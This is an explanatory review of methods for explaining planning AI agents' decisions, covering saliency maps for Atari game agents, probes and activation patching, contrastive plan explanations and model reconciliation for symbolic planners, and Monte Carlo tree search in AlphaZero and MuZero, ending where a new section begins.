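# Explaining the decisions of AI agents that plan with internal world models

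## Why a planning agent is harder to explain than a reactive one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Chess programs and language models that book flights are both agents. An agent's policy is the rule or network that maps what it has observed to its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a general form in which a policy takes the task and the history of observations and actions so far, and returns a probability for each possible action.

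A reactive agent, such as a thermostat, maps the current observation to an action without predicting consequences. A planning agent forms possible courses of action and chooses between them by evaluating their predicted consequences. The predictions come from a world model, which is whatever part of the agent predicts how its surroundings will change, in particular after its own actions. Programmers may write this model by hand, or a neural network may learn it from experience.

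An agent needs a common measure to compare consequences. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, that measure is usually value, the total future reward the agent expects from a state. Later rewards usually count for less. If the coming rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for game-playing agents, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

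Researchers call an agent model-based if its builders gave it an explicit world model, and model-free if they trained it without one. These labels describe only how the agent was built. As Zhu points out, a policy often has to capture something of how its environment behaves to choose well, so a model-free agent may still learn an implicit world model, and may even plan.

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a delivery robot that has two routes to a customer. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed. The long road always takes 20.

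Robot A assigns a probability of 0.5 to the bridge being closed. Its expected time by bridge is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 minutes, so it takes the road. Robot B assigns a probability of 0.1, so its expected time by bridge is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 minutes. But B's goal also includes a penalty for using bridges, equivalent to 15 extra minutes. This raises the bridge's total to 28 minutes, so B takes the road too.

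Now a dispatcher tells both robots that the bridge is open. A's estimate for the bridge route drops to 10 minutes, so A switches to it. B's estimate drops to 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, which is still longer than the 20 minutes by road, so B stays on the road.

A reactive robot might also have taken the road, simply because its policy turns left at that junction. To explain the turn, we would look for what in the camera image triggered it. Researchers have worked on this kind of problem for years, mostly with video games, and have found it difficult, even though it is easier than explaining a planning agent's decision.

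### Heat maps for a reactive game player

Researchers usually test explanation methods on networks that play Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. The standard technique is attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The scores are often shown as a heat map, called a saliency map. Some attribution methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while others alter part of the picture and measure how the output changes.

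*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) takes the second approach. The program blurs a small round patch of the current frame, feeds the altered frame to the network, and compares the network's scores for the possible actions before and after. Half the squared distance between the two sets of scores gives the heat at that spot on a heat map. The program moves the patch five pixels and repeats until it has covered the screen. It makes a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of value. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, makes the network less certain where the ball is, and if the action scores change a lot, the ball must have mattered to them.

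The maps came with stories. In Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it, scoring quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the value map light up at the tunnel's location within about 20 frames and stay lit, and they described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode". Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map showed little apart from the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. (These agents carried some memory from frame to frame, so they were not purely reactive, but nobody had given them a world model.)

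In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined whether such maps support the causal stories that people tell about them. They first looked at how other researchers were using the maps. Starting from 90 papers, they found 11 that used heat maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 separate claims. Forty of the claims went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of what it was doing. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were almost impossible to disprove, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

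Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. Blurring the screen produces a picture that the game could never produce, so they changed the state of the game and let it draw the screen as usual. If the map highlights the tunnel because the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should move the highlight with it.

Shifting the bricks to the left weakened the glow, and shifting them to the right strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The glow depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, contrary to what we would expect if the agent aims at tunnels.

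The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game somewhat like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in the game. The researchers reset the score to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but the score's brightness over time stayed almost the same as in an unaltered game. So the score did affect the agent's play, but its brightness gave almost no indication of how much harm a change would do.

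The measurements gave little support to the last explanation, that enemies glow when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them, though it had looked right to people watching the videos. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were only weakly related, and the direction of the relation differed between enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on brightness.

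They concluded that heat maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. The experiments show that a plausible explanation based on a heat map can be false, and that studying the map more closely will not reveal the error. They do not show how often this happens, because they covered only two games and one kind of agent, a choice the researchers called arbitrary.

### What later tests found

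In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that first list the objects on the screen and then choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the enemy paddle follow the ball, so the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball correlate at above 99%.

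Ordinary deep networks also relied on the enemy paddle. When it was made invisible but kept playing, these agents did no better than random play. Their heat maps had looked normal, highlighting the ball and both paddles as one would hope for a competent player. The altered game was still playable, since an agent that never received the enemy's position could play both versions.

The heat map was arguably right to highlight the enemy paddle, but it could not show which of the three highlighted objects the network relied on, or what the network used it for.

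*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many more games, mostly by making the games easier. In one variation of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the cars stand still. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of 15 altered games. The deep agents got much worse on most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Such a drop shows that an agent was not relying on what a human viewer would have supposed, but it does not identify what the agent was relying on.

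Heat maps have also had some success when researchers treated them as measurements and then tested what they implied. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the heat on each object in Breakout and tracked the totals through training. By the end, agents trained with DQN and a close variant (methods that learn a value for each action) had about 60% of their heat on the bricks. Agents trained with two other common methods, A2C and PPO, had about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN-type agents failed almost completely and the others played as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which had little heat on them, made no measurable difference to any agent.

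Atrey and colleagues recommended using the map this way, to form a hypothesis that an experiment then tests. This experiment shows only that the look of the bricks matters to these agents, not how they use it.

Explanations of a deep network's moves in a game are also hard to check. No independent record exists of what drove a move, so no one can tell whether a heat map is right. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) may help. It re-creates the Atari console in a form that attribution methods can work on, and the re-creation matches a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games tested. Since every step inside the console is known, a researcher can use an attribution method to identify which byte of the program produced a given pixel and then check the result. This can expose a bad attribution method, but it cannot confirm an explanation of any particular agent, because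 the agent is separate from the console. So far, the only demonstration is qualitative and traces the path from the joystick to the screen.

### What a network holds and what it uses

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider attribution useful for triage and debugging but insufficient for explaining how a network computes its answer. To explain that, researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers that a network's units take on as it processes an input. The activations that encode a situation together form a latent state, and they aren't guaranteed to mean anything to people.

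A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. To probe the delivery robot, researchers would record its activations on many days, label each recording by whether the robot had been warned of a closure, and train the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain information about the warning.

Activation patching is a way to test whether part of a network influences its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If its output shifts toward that of the first run, the copied part influences the output.

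Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what depends on it. A refined version deletes only the information that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a well-known result of this kind from 2021, in which Elazar and colleagues found that how accurately a probe can read a property need not correlate with how much the network's task depends on that property.

Steering means changing internal activations or weights to push behaviour in a predicted direction. A common method is to calculate the difference between the average activations for two kinds of behaviour, then add a multiple of it while the network runs. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that it can be brittle and that the added values may change behaviour in a way that has little to do with how the network normally makes decisions.

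A probe finds what information can be read from a network, while patching, ablation and steering test what information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a simple case where a probe could read information that the network did not use, and the network used information that the probe did not read well.

Huang and Chang's network counts black shapes in a picture. It cuts the picture into patches, processes them through 12 layers, and gathers its answer in a separate summary slot. Huang and Chang ran it on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed. In the middle layers, they copied the activity at the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though probes could read the total only poorly from such patches at that depth. In the final layers, probes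 read the total from the patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patches' activity no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the summary slot by the middle layers, but copying the slot's activity changed the answer only in the last layers.

This is a small network on an artificial task, so we can't tell from it how common such mismatches are in agents. But it does show that a probe can read information from a network that the network doesn't act on.

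Conversely, a patch that leaves an agent's action unchanged may still have changed the calculation behind it. Suppose a researcher finds the activations in delivery robot B that encode the chance of a closure and patches in the ones for "certainly open". The figure for the bridge falls from 28 to 25, so B does take the state of the bridge into account, but it still takes the road because the figure has not fallen below 20. It therefore helps to measure the scores of the options as well as the final choice, as Huang and Chang did when they tracked the gap between the network's scores for "two" and "one".

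With these tools, we can describe more exactly the four difficulties that make the two robots harder to explain than a network that plays Pong.

### The reason lies in a predicted state

Robot A chooses its route at the depot, where its camera picture doesn't show a closed bridge. It takes the road because it predicts, with probability 0.5, that it would find the bridge closed, a situation it will never reach. A heat map can only score parts of the input, so at best it will highlight whatever the prediction was based on, perhaps the clock on the depot wall.

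Suppose the saliency map does highlight the clock. The dispatcher might guess that the bridge tends to close at that hour, that the robot is late, or that it avoids rush-hour traffic on the bridge. All of these fit the map. Atrey and colleagues found the same problem in Breakout, but here the agent also makes a prediction between seeing the pixels and acting. To choose among the guesses, the dispatcher would have to find that prediction, and in a network that learned its own world model, it is in an unlabeled latent state.

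Finding one predicted future may not be enough to explain a decision either. A rollout is a sequence of future states and rewards produced by running a world model forward. Every rollout of A's trip over the bridge takes either 10 minutes or 40, but A's decision depends on the average of 25 minutes, which doesn't appear in any single rollout. Someone who saw only the 10-minute rollout would think A had made a mistake.

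### Different beliefs and goals produce the same action

Let p be the probability that a robot gives to a closed bridge, and d its dislike of bridges, measured in minutes. The bridge then counts as 10 + 30p + d minutes, and the robot takes the road whenever 30p + d is greater than 10. Robot A, with p = 0.5 and d = 0, reaches 15. Robot B, with p = 0.1 and d = 15, reaches 18. A robot that is certain the bridge is open and dislikes bridges by 11 minutes also takes the road, and so do endless other combinations. A log of a hundred identical trips tells an observer that 30p + d exceeds 10, and nothing more. (How far behaviour can reveal beliefs and goals in general is a question with formal answers, which the section on recovering a world model takes up.)

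The difference matters when somebody wants to change what the robots do. Robot A needs a live report on the bridge, but such a report would be useless for robot B, whose owner should look at the penalty.

Only some experiments can tell the robots apart. Telling both that the bridge is closed changes nothing, because both were already taking the road. Telling both that it is open does distinguish them. Roadworks that lengthen the road journey to 26 minutes would too. A would switch to the bridge, which it expects to take 25 minutes, while B would stay on the road because it still counts the bridge as 28.

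The Pong example had a similar problem, but the doubt was about which part of the input mattered. Following the ball and following the enemy paddle led to the same moves as long as the two moved together, and hiding the paddle showed which one the agent was following. An observer of the two robots could know exactly which inputs matter, and that both robots received identical ones, and still not know whether a robot chose the road out of caution about closures or out of dislike.

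### The rejected option is part of the reason

Twenty minutes is a good time only in comparison with the bridge, so "It took the road because the road takes 20 minutes" is true of both robots but doesn't explain either one's choice. The dispatcher probably wants a contrastive explanation, meaning a reason why the robot took one action rather than another. Robot A chose the road because the bridge would take 25 minutes on average. Robot B chose it because, although the bridge would take only 13 minutes, crossing it carries a penalty of 15. Neither robot's trip record contains its figures for the bridge, because neither robot went near it.

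There is less to explain about the options a reactive network rejects. The network usually produces a score for every available action, including those it does not take, and the method of Greydanus and colleagues compares those scores. But a low score for "left" is only a number, whereas a planning agent also predicts what would happen if it went left, evaluates those events, and rejects the option at a particular point in its planning.

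A planning agent can have a great many possible plans to compare. Ten junctions in a row with two exits each give 1,024 routes. An explanation has to pick out the few that mattered, and it also has to answer questions about options the agent never considered. If the dispatcher asks why A did not wait ten minutes for news of the bridge, the reason may be that A never considered waiting, or that it did and waiting scored worse. These are different explanations, but the robot's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

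### The decision may come long before the action

Robot A compares its routes at the depot and turns onto the road at a junction twelve minutes later. An investigator who examines the network at the moment of the turn may find nothing about bridges, only an instruction to turn left at the next sign. A heat map would highlight the sign, and A would look like a reactive agent.

Interventions can fail in the same way. At nine o'clock, patching "certainly open" into A's estimate would have made it cross the bridge. At twelve minutes past nine, the same intervention would do nothing if A no longer consulted the estimate, even if a probe could still read it. Similarly, in the final layers of the counting network, probes could accurately read the total from the patches, but copying the patches no longer changed the answer.

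So an investigator has to examine the trajectory, the whole sequence of observations, internal states and actions in one run, and most existing tools were not made for that. Atrey and colleagues studied agents without memory and expected their method to work poorly for repeated interventions on agents with memory. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism about systems built on language models, which may plan and act over many steps. They argue that current techniques come mainly from work on static models, but in these systems a small early error can spread through every step that depends on it. The investigator then has to work out which earlier moment to examine, which is even harder if the surroundings have changed since.

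## Symbolic planners: explaining a plan when the model is written down

The two delivery robots were hard to explain partly because nobody could read their predictions and goals. Anyone who knows the notation can read those of a symbolic planner. Programmers write its world model by hand in a formal language, most often PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which dates from 1998. This makes symbolic planners the easiest planning agents to explain, though explaining their plans still takes work.

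### The parts of a planning problem

In PDDL, a state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, such as "the robot is at the depot". Any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts to make true. The planner looks for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

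For the delivery robot, the action "cross the bridge" has the precondition "at the depot" and makes "at the customer" true. Classical planning, the simplest kind, has no probabilities, so the model lists the bridge as either open (10 minutes to cross) or closed (40 minutes).

The planner returns a list of steps, here "take the long road". Krarup, Krivic and colleagues point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) that such a list shows how to reach the goal but not why the planner chose those steps. In principle the reasons are all in the model, but to find them, users would have to work out the other possible plans and compare their costs, which is what they wanted the planner to do.

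A program could also show users the search that led to the plan, but search trees soon grow too large to read, as the next section describes. Most of the research below therefore explains plans using only the model, regardless of which algorithm found them.

### Asking about a different plan

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings to find out what people want to know about plans. The participants asked 168 questions, including 157 "why" questions, and the researchers classed about 90% of the 168 as contrastive. Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions).

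A "why" question is clearer when it states the alternative. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly said, "That's where the money is." That explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

In Krarup and colleagues' method, the user names an alternative and the planner must produce a plan that includes it. Suppose delivery robot B's model lists the bridge as open, and the dispatcher asks why B isn't using it. The program adds "has crossed the bridge" to the goal and runs the planner again. The new plan has a cost of 25, compared with 20 for the road. The dispatcher can see in the model that 15 of the 25 is the penalty for bridges, which took an experiment to learn when the model wasn't readable.

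Their example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets between six shelves. A robot has to set up a shelf before a pallet can go on it. It can't do this while carrying a pallet, and it blocks the shelf for the other robot while it stands there. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up both destination shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom stops at the shelf that holds the second pallet, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load that pallet.

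The program turns this question into the constraint that Tom must load that pallet at that shelf. It then copies the model, gives the loading action an extra effect that records that it has happened, and adds this record to the goal. The same planner solves the altered problem, and a separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences in colour.

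The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer. We can work out why by comparing the two plans. Tom has to set up the destination shelf before picking up the pallet, so it drives there, comes back for the pallet and drives there again. Meanwhile, Jerry waits one shelf away for 11 minutes because Tom needs the shelf where Jerry has to unload. The program doesn't state any of this, so the user has to find it in two lists of about a dozen actions each.

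Forcing an action into a plan also doesn't guarantee that the action serves a purpose. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner adds that step and otherwise keeps the old plan, leaving the shelf unused. The resulting plan takes 23.004 minutes. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter version that requires the step to contribute to the goal. That plan takes 29.003 minutes, and Tom unloads a pallet at shelf 4 only to pick it up again. The shelf has no use in this delivery, but a user might conclude that using it adds nine minutes.

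### When the planner had no good reason

The comparison makes most sense if the original plan is optimal, but many planners return the best plan they have found when time runs out. Krarup and colleagues asked a planner randomly generated questions about problems from planning competitions. On the harder problems, many of the forced plans were better than the originals. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171.

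In that case, the true answer to "why not the other action?" is that the planner failed to find a better plan. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the decision. A comparison of two plans can't be fully faithful here because it leaves out the planner's search, which helped produce the decision. The comparison can still expose the mistake, which may be more useful to the dispatcher.

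The planner returned no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 altered problems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses such failures in systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a controlled water tank. No algorithm can decide every planning problem of this kind, so a failure may mean that no plan exists or only that the planner didn't find one. Sarwar's method checks whether any course of action up to a fixed bound could reach the goal. If none can, the user learns that the alternative is impossible within that bound.

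When a planning problem has no solution, users want to know why. For some such problems, Sarwar finds a small set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to goals. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. These two goals conflict, so the answer to "How can I find time to cook?" is that the parent would have to skip the match.

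### Do comparisons help users?

Krarup and colleagues tested their program on 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw only the two plans side by side. The first group's median rating of how satisfying the explanations were was 4 out of 5, and the second group's was 3. Both groups received alternative plans, so the result supports the highlighting more than it supports contrastive explanation. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than understanding. Some participants still wanted the logic behind a decision, or an explanation written as a sentence.

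Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does produce such reasons. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents choose among plans that programmers wrote in advance. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The contrastive explanation, which covers only why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive explanations and trusted the system more after reading them. But providing an explanation had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

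### When the user has a different model

In the cases so far, the user and the planner mostly agree about the world, but the user hasn't worked out the consequences. Often, though, a plan looks odd because the user's beliefs about the world differ from the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that an explanation should then correct the user's model, but only as far as needed to make sense of the plan.

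Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, counted as infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. The plan is optimal in the robot's model R, so C(π, R) = C*(R). It puzzles the user because in the user's model H something else looks cheaper, or because the plan shouldn't work at all, so that C(π, H) > C*(H). A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all true in R, that turns H into a model H′ for which

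C(π, H′) = C*(H′).

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest such set.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the road, which it knows takes 20 minutes, because it also knows that the bridge is closed. The dispatcher believes that the bridge is open and that the road takes 30 minutes. With two differing facts there are four possible sets of corrections:

| Corrections | Cost of road in the dispatcher's model | Cost of bridge | Is the road optimal? |
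|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | No |
| The road takes 20 minutes | 20 | 10 | No |
| The bridge is closed | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Both | 20 | 40 | Yes |

The smallest explanation that works is "the bridge is closed". It leaves out the dispatcher's error about the road because that error didn't affect the choice of route. The dispatcher now agrees with the route but still expects the delivery ten minutes later than it will arrive.

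An explanation that leaves out a difference between the robot's model and the user's can fail when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its tucking action does both. A user who knows none of this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks before driving. "Driving requires a tucked arm" is a complete explanation. But if the user later hears that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan stops making sense, because in the user's model tucking doesn't lower the torso. A longer explanation avoids this by telling the user that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. After those two corrections, the plan stays optimal in the user's model whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

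Finding the smallest set can be slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections it tries. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. But in a set of block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were always enough. Several sets may tie for smallest, and according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users don't value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory.

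### Reconciliation with real users

In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people, using a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had changed a building's layout. In the first experiment, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on the map. Those given no instruction about length mostly marked every difference, while those told to use as little information as possible mostly arrived at the smallest complete explanation. Some also added other kinds of explanation, such as a comparison with the cost of a particular alternative route.

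In the second experiment, 27 people had the outdated map and judged whether the robot's route was optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. The researchers didn't compare them with people who judged the same routes without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The explanations were also corrections to a map, which are among the easiest corrections to understand.

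### Choosing a plan that people can follow

Instead of explaining a plan that looks odd to the user, a robot can choose one that is optimal, or nearly so, in the user's model. This is called explicable planning. The delivery robot would drive to the bridge, as the dispatcher expects, and take 20 minutes longer than it would by the road. The route would be based on the dispatcher's false belief, which nothing would have corrected beforehand.

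In the rescue game, plans that needed fewer corrections had higher costs. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans averaged 16 and needed none. The comparison is rough because these averages come from partly different sets of maps. People still asked for an explanation of about a third of the fully explicable plans. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people's difficulty in seeing that a route is optimal even on their own map.

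Legible planning instead aims to let an observer recognise the agent's goal early. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström model an observer who considers several possible goals. For each goal, the program divides the lowest possible plan cost by the lowest cost of a plan that includes the actions seen so far. Suppose a robot could reach the kitchen in 10 steps or the laboratory in 8. Counting the moves it has already made, the kitchen still takes 10 steps in total, but the laboratory now takes 12. The ratio is 1 for the kitchen and 0.67 for the laboratory, so the observer considers the kitchen more likely. The planner generates up to 200 different plans for its true goal, scores each by how much it makes that goal stand out, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

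With no penalty for length, the chosen plans scored 54% higher on legibility than the optimal plans across nine planning domains, but they were also about twice as long. In block-stacking, they were about six times as long. With the strongest penalty, the plans were no longer than the optimal ones, but legibility rose by just 1%. The observer in these tests was a formula, so it is still unknown whether people would find the plans easier to read. Even a perfectly legible plan shows only where the robot is going, not why it took one route to that goal rather than another.

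### Guessing what the user believes

Model reconciliation needs the user's model as input. Chakraborti and colleagues stated in 2017 that they assume the robot has this model, in PDDL, and that the user can find optimal plans as well as the planner can. The first assumption held in the rescue game because the researchers had handed out the maps.

The method can fail if the agent guesses wrong about what the person knows. If the delivery robot wrongly assumes that the dispatcher has heard about the bridge, it calculates that the road costs 30 and the bridge 40 in the dispatcher's model. The road is already optimal in that model, so the robot offers no explanation, and the dispatcher stays puzzled.

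The question-based method of Krarup and colleagues doesn't need the user's model, because users show what is bothering them by what they ask. But they have to use the planner's names for objects and actions. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate questions into formal ones and answers back into English, leaving the calculation to the planner. Even with free wording, lay users in their pilot study often struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range, so the system now suggests some.

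*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), removes the need for a complete user model for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model searches the robot's lists of known objects, objects in view and blocked actions to find where the user and the robot differ. If the user objects ("But the microwave is open!"), the program can change the robot's model. This matters because the robot may be wrong, and the 2017 method only corrects the user.

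Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure caused by an object missing from the robot's view. When the cause was an unmet precondition, 79% of its explanations were correct. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's database. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. However, this part of the test covered only 11 situations, and the researchers haven't yet tried the system in a user study. A dictionary also works only when there are named facts to translate, and a model learned by a neural network may not have them, as the section on MuZero describes.

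## Tree search: every step is recorded, but there are too many to read

Most of the methods for symbolic planners explain a plan from the model alone, regardless of which algorithm found it. That isn't enough for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the planning algorithm in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). MCTS usually has to stop before it is sure of the best action, so its choice depends on which futures it has examined by then. Baier and Kaisers (2020) point out in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that two runs on the same problem may build different trees and choose different actions.

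In principle, we can inspect all of those futures. AlphaZero's world model is just the rules of the game, which programmers wrote, and a program can save every position the search reaches. But AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second and had a minute per move in its matches (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). At that rate, it could search nearly five million positions for a single move.

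### How the search works

The search tree starts at the current position, the root. Each branch is an action that leads to the position that would follow. The program grows the tree by running many simulations, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows branches already in the tree, using a rule to choose between them, until it reaches a new position.
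2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the position is. The classic method is to finish the game with random moves and see who wins. AlphaZero uses a neural network's estimate of value instead.
4. Backup: it returns along the path to the root and updates the statistics of every action on the way.

If an action has N visits and an average value of Q, and a new simulation returns G, the new average is (N·Q + G)/(N + 1). In a two-player game, the program scores each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so it also searches for good replies by the opponent.

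The selection rule has to divide the simulations between actions that have done well and actions that have had little testing. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced a popular rule for this in 2006, which adds a bonus for "newness" to each action's win rate. AlphaZero also uses a prior, which is the probability its network gives to each action before any search. So does its successor MuZero, which searches inside a learned model (the subject of the next section). At each position, the program chooses the action a with the highest value of

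Q(a) + c · π(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N(a) is the number of those simulations. ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions at that position, π(a) is the prior, and c sets the weight of the bonus. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. It is about 1.29 after 800 simulations, the number that both programs used per move when training on board games.

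Suppose a chess program has run 100 simulations and is comparing three moves, with c = 1.25:

| Move | Prior π | Visits N | Value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Bishop | 0.3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Pawn | 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The next simulation goes to the bishop move, which has the highest score. But if the search stops now, the program plays the knight move, because outside training it plays the move with the most visits. *Learning to Play* explains that a high win rate may come from just a few simulations, but a move usually gets many visits only if it keeps doing well.

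The program chose the knight move over the bishop move because the knight move had more visits, which came from a prior twice as high. The bishop move had better simulated results, so it would be false to tell a user that the program chose the knight because it led to better results. If the values stayed the same, the bishop move would overtake the knight move in visits after about 145 more simulations. A full explanation therefore has to include the prior, the simulated outcomes and the point at which the search stopped.

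Silver and colleagues trained the network to match the results of its own earlier searches, so the prior of 0.6 summarizes what the program found in many other games. The tree for this move contains none of those searches. The network may also do some lookahead itself, as the section on Leela Chess Zero describes.

### Cutting the tree down

Baier and Kaisers explain a tree by having a program first pick a few positions and actions to show, then summarise everything below them. They built tools that do this for Connect Four and for Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board.

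Users can ask why the program recommends a move, or why it doesn't recommend a particular alternative. The program shows the line of play it rates most likely, along with some of the other moves at each step. It then compares all the simulated futures that follow the recommended move and the alternative. In Connect Four, for example, it shows which groups of four discs each move makes more likely. In Breakthrough, it shows how likely each piece is to be captured. Each probability is the proportion of simulations in which the event happened.

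Such comparisons are easy for a player to understand, but they cover only the kinds of event the programmers chose in advance. If a move is good for some other reason, the program will still produce a neat comparison, with no sign that the reason is missing.

Users can also tell the program to search an action further, because an action sometimes has few visits when its first few simulations went badly by chance. The program then reports whether its recommendation has changed. Baier and Kaisers haven't tested any of these tools on users.

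In *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, Bustin and Goldman (2024) propose using measures from information theory to reduce the tree. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of choices is, illustrates how this could work. The 60, 30 and 10 visits in the chess example have an entropy of about 1.3 bits, whereas 98, 1 and 1 would have about 0.16. A program could hide positions with low entropy, since there is little choice to explain. But a position with only one sensible reply can be the reason a plan fails, as when the opponent recaptures a piece.

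### Asking questions about the tree

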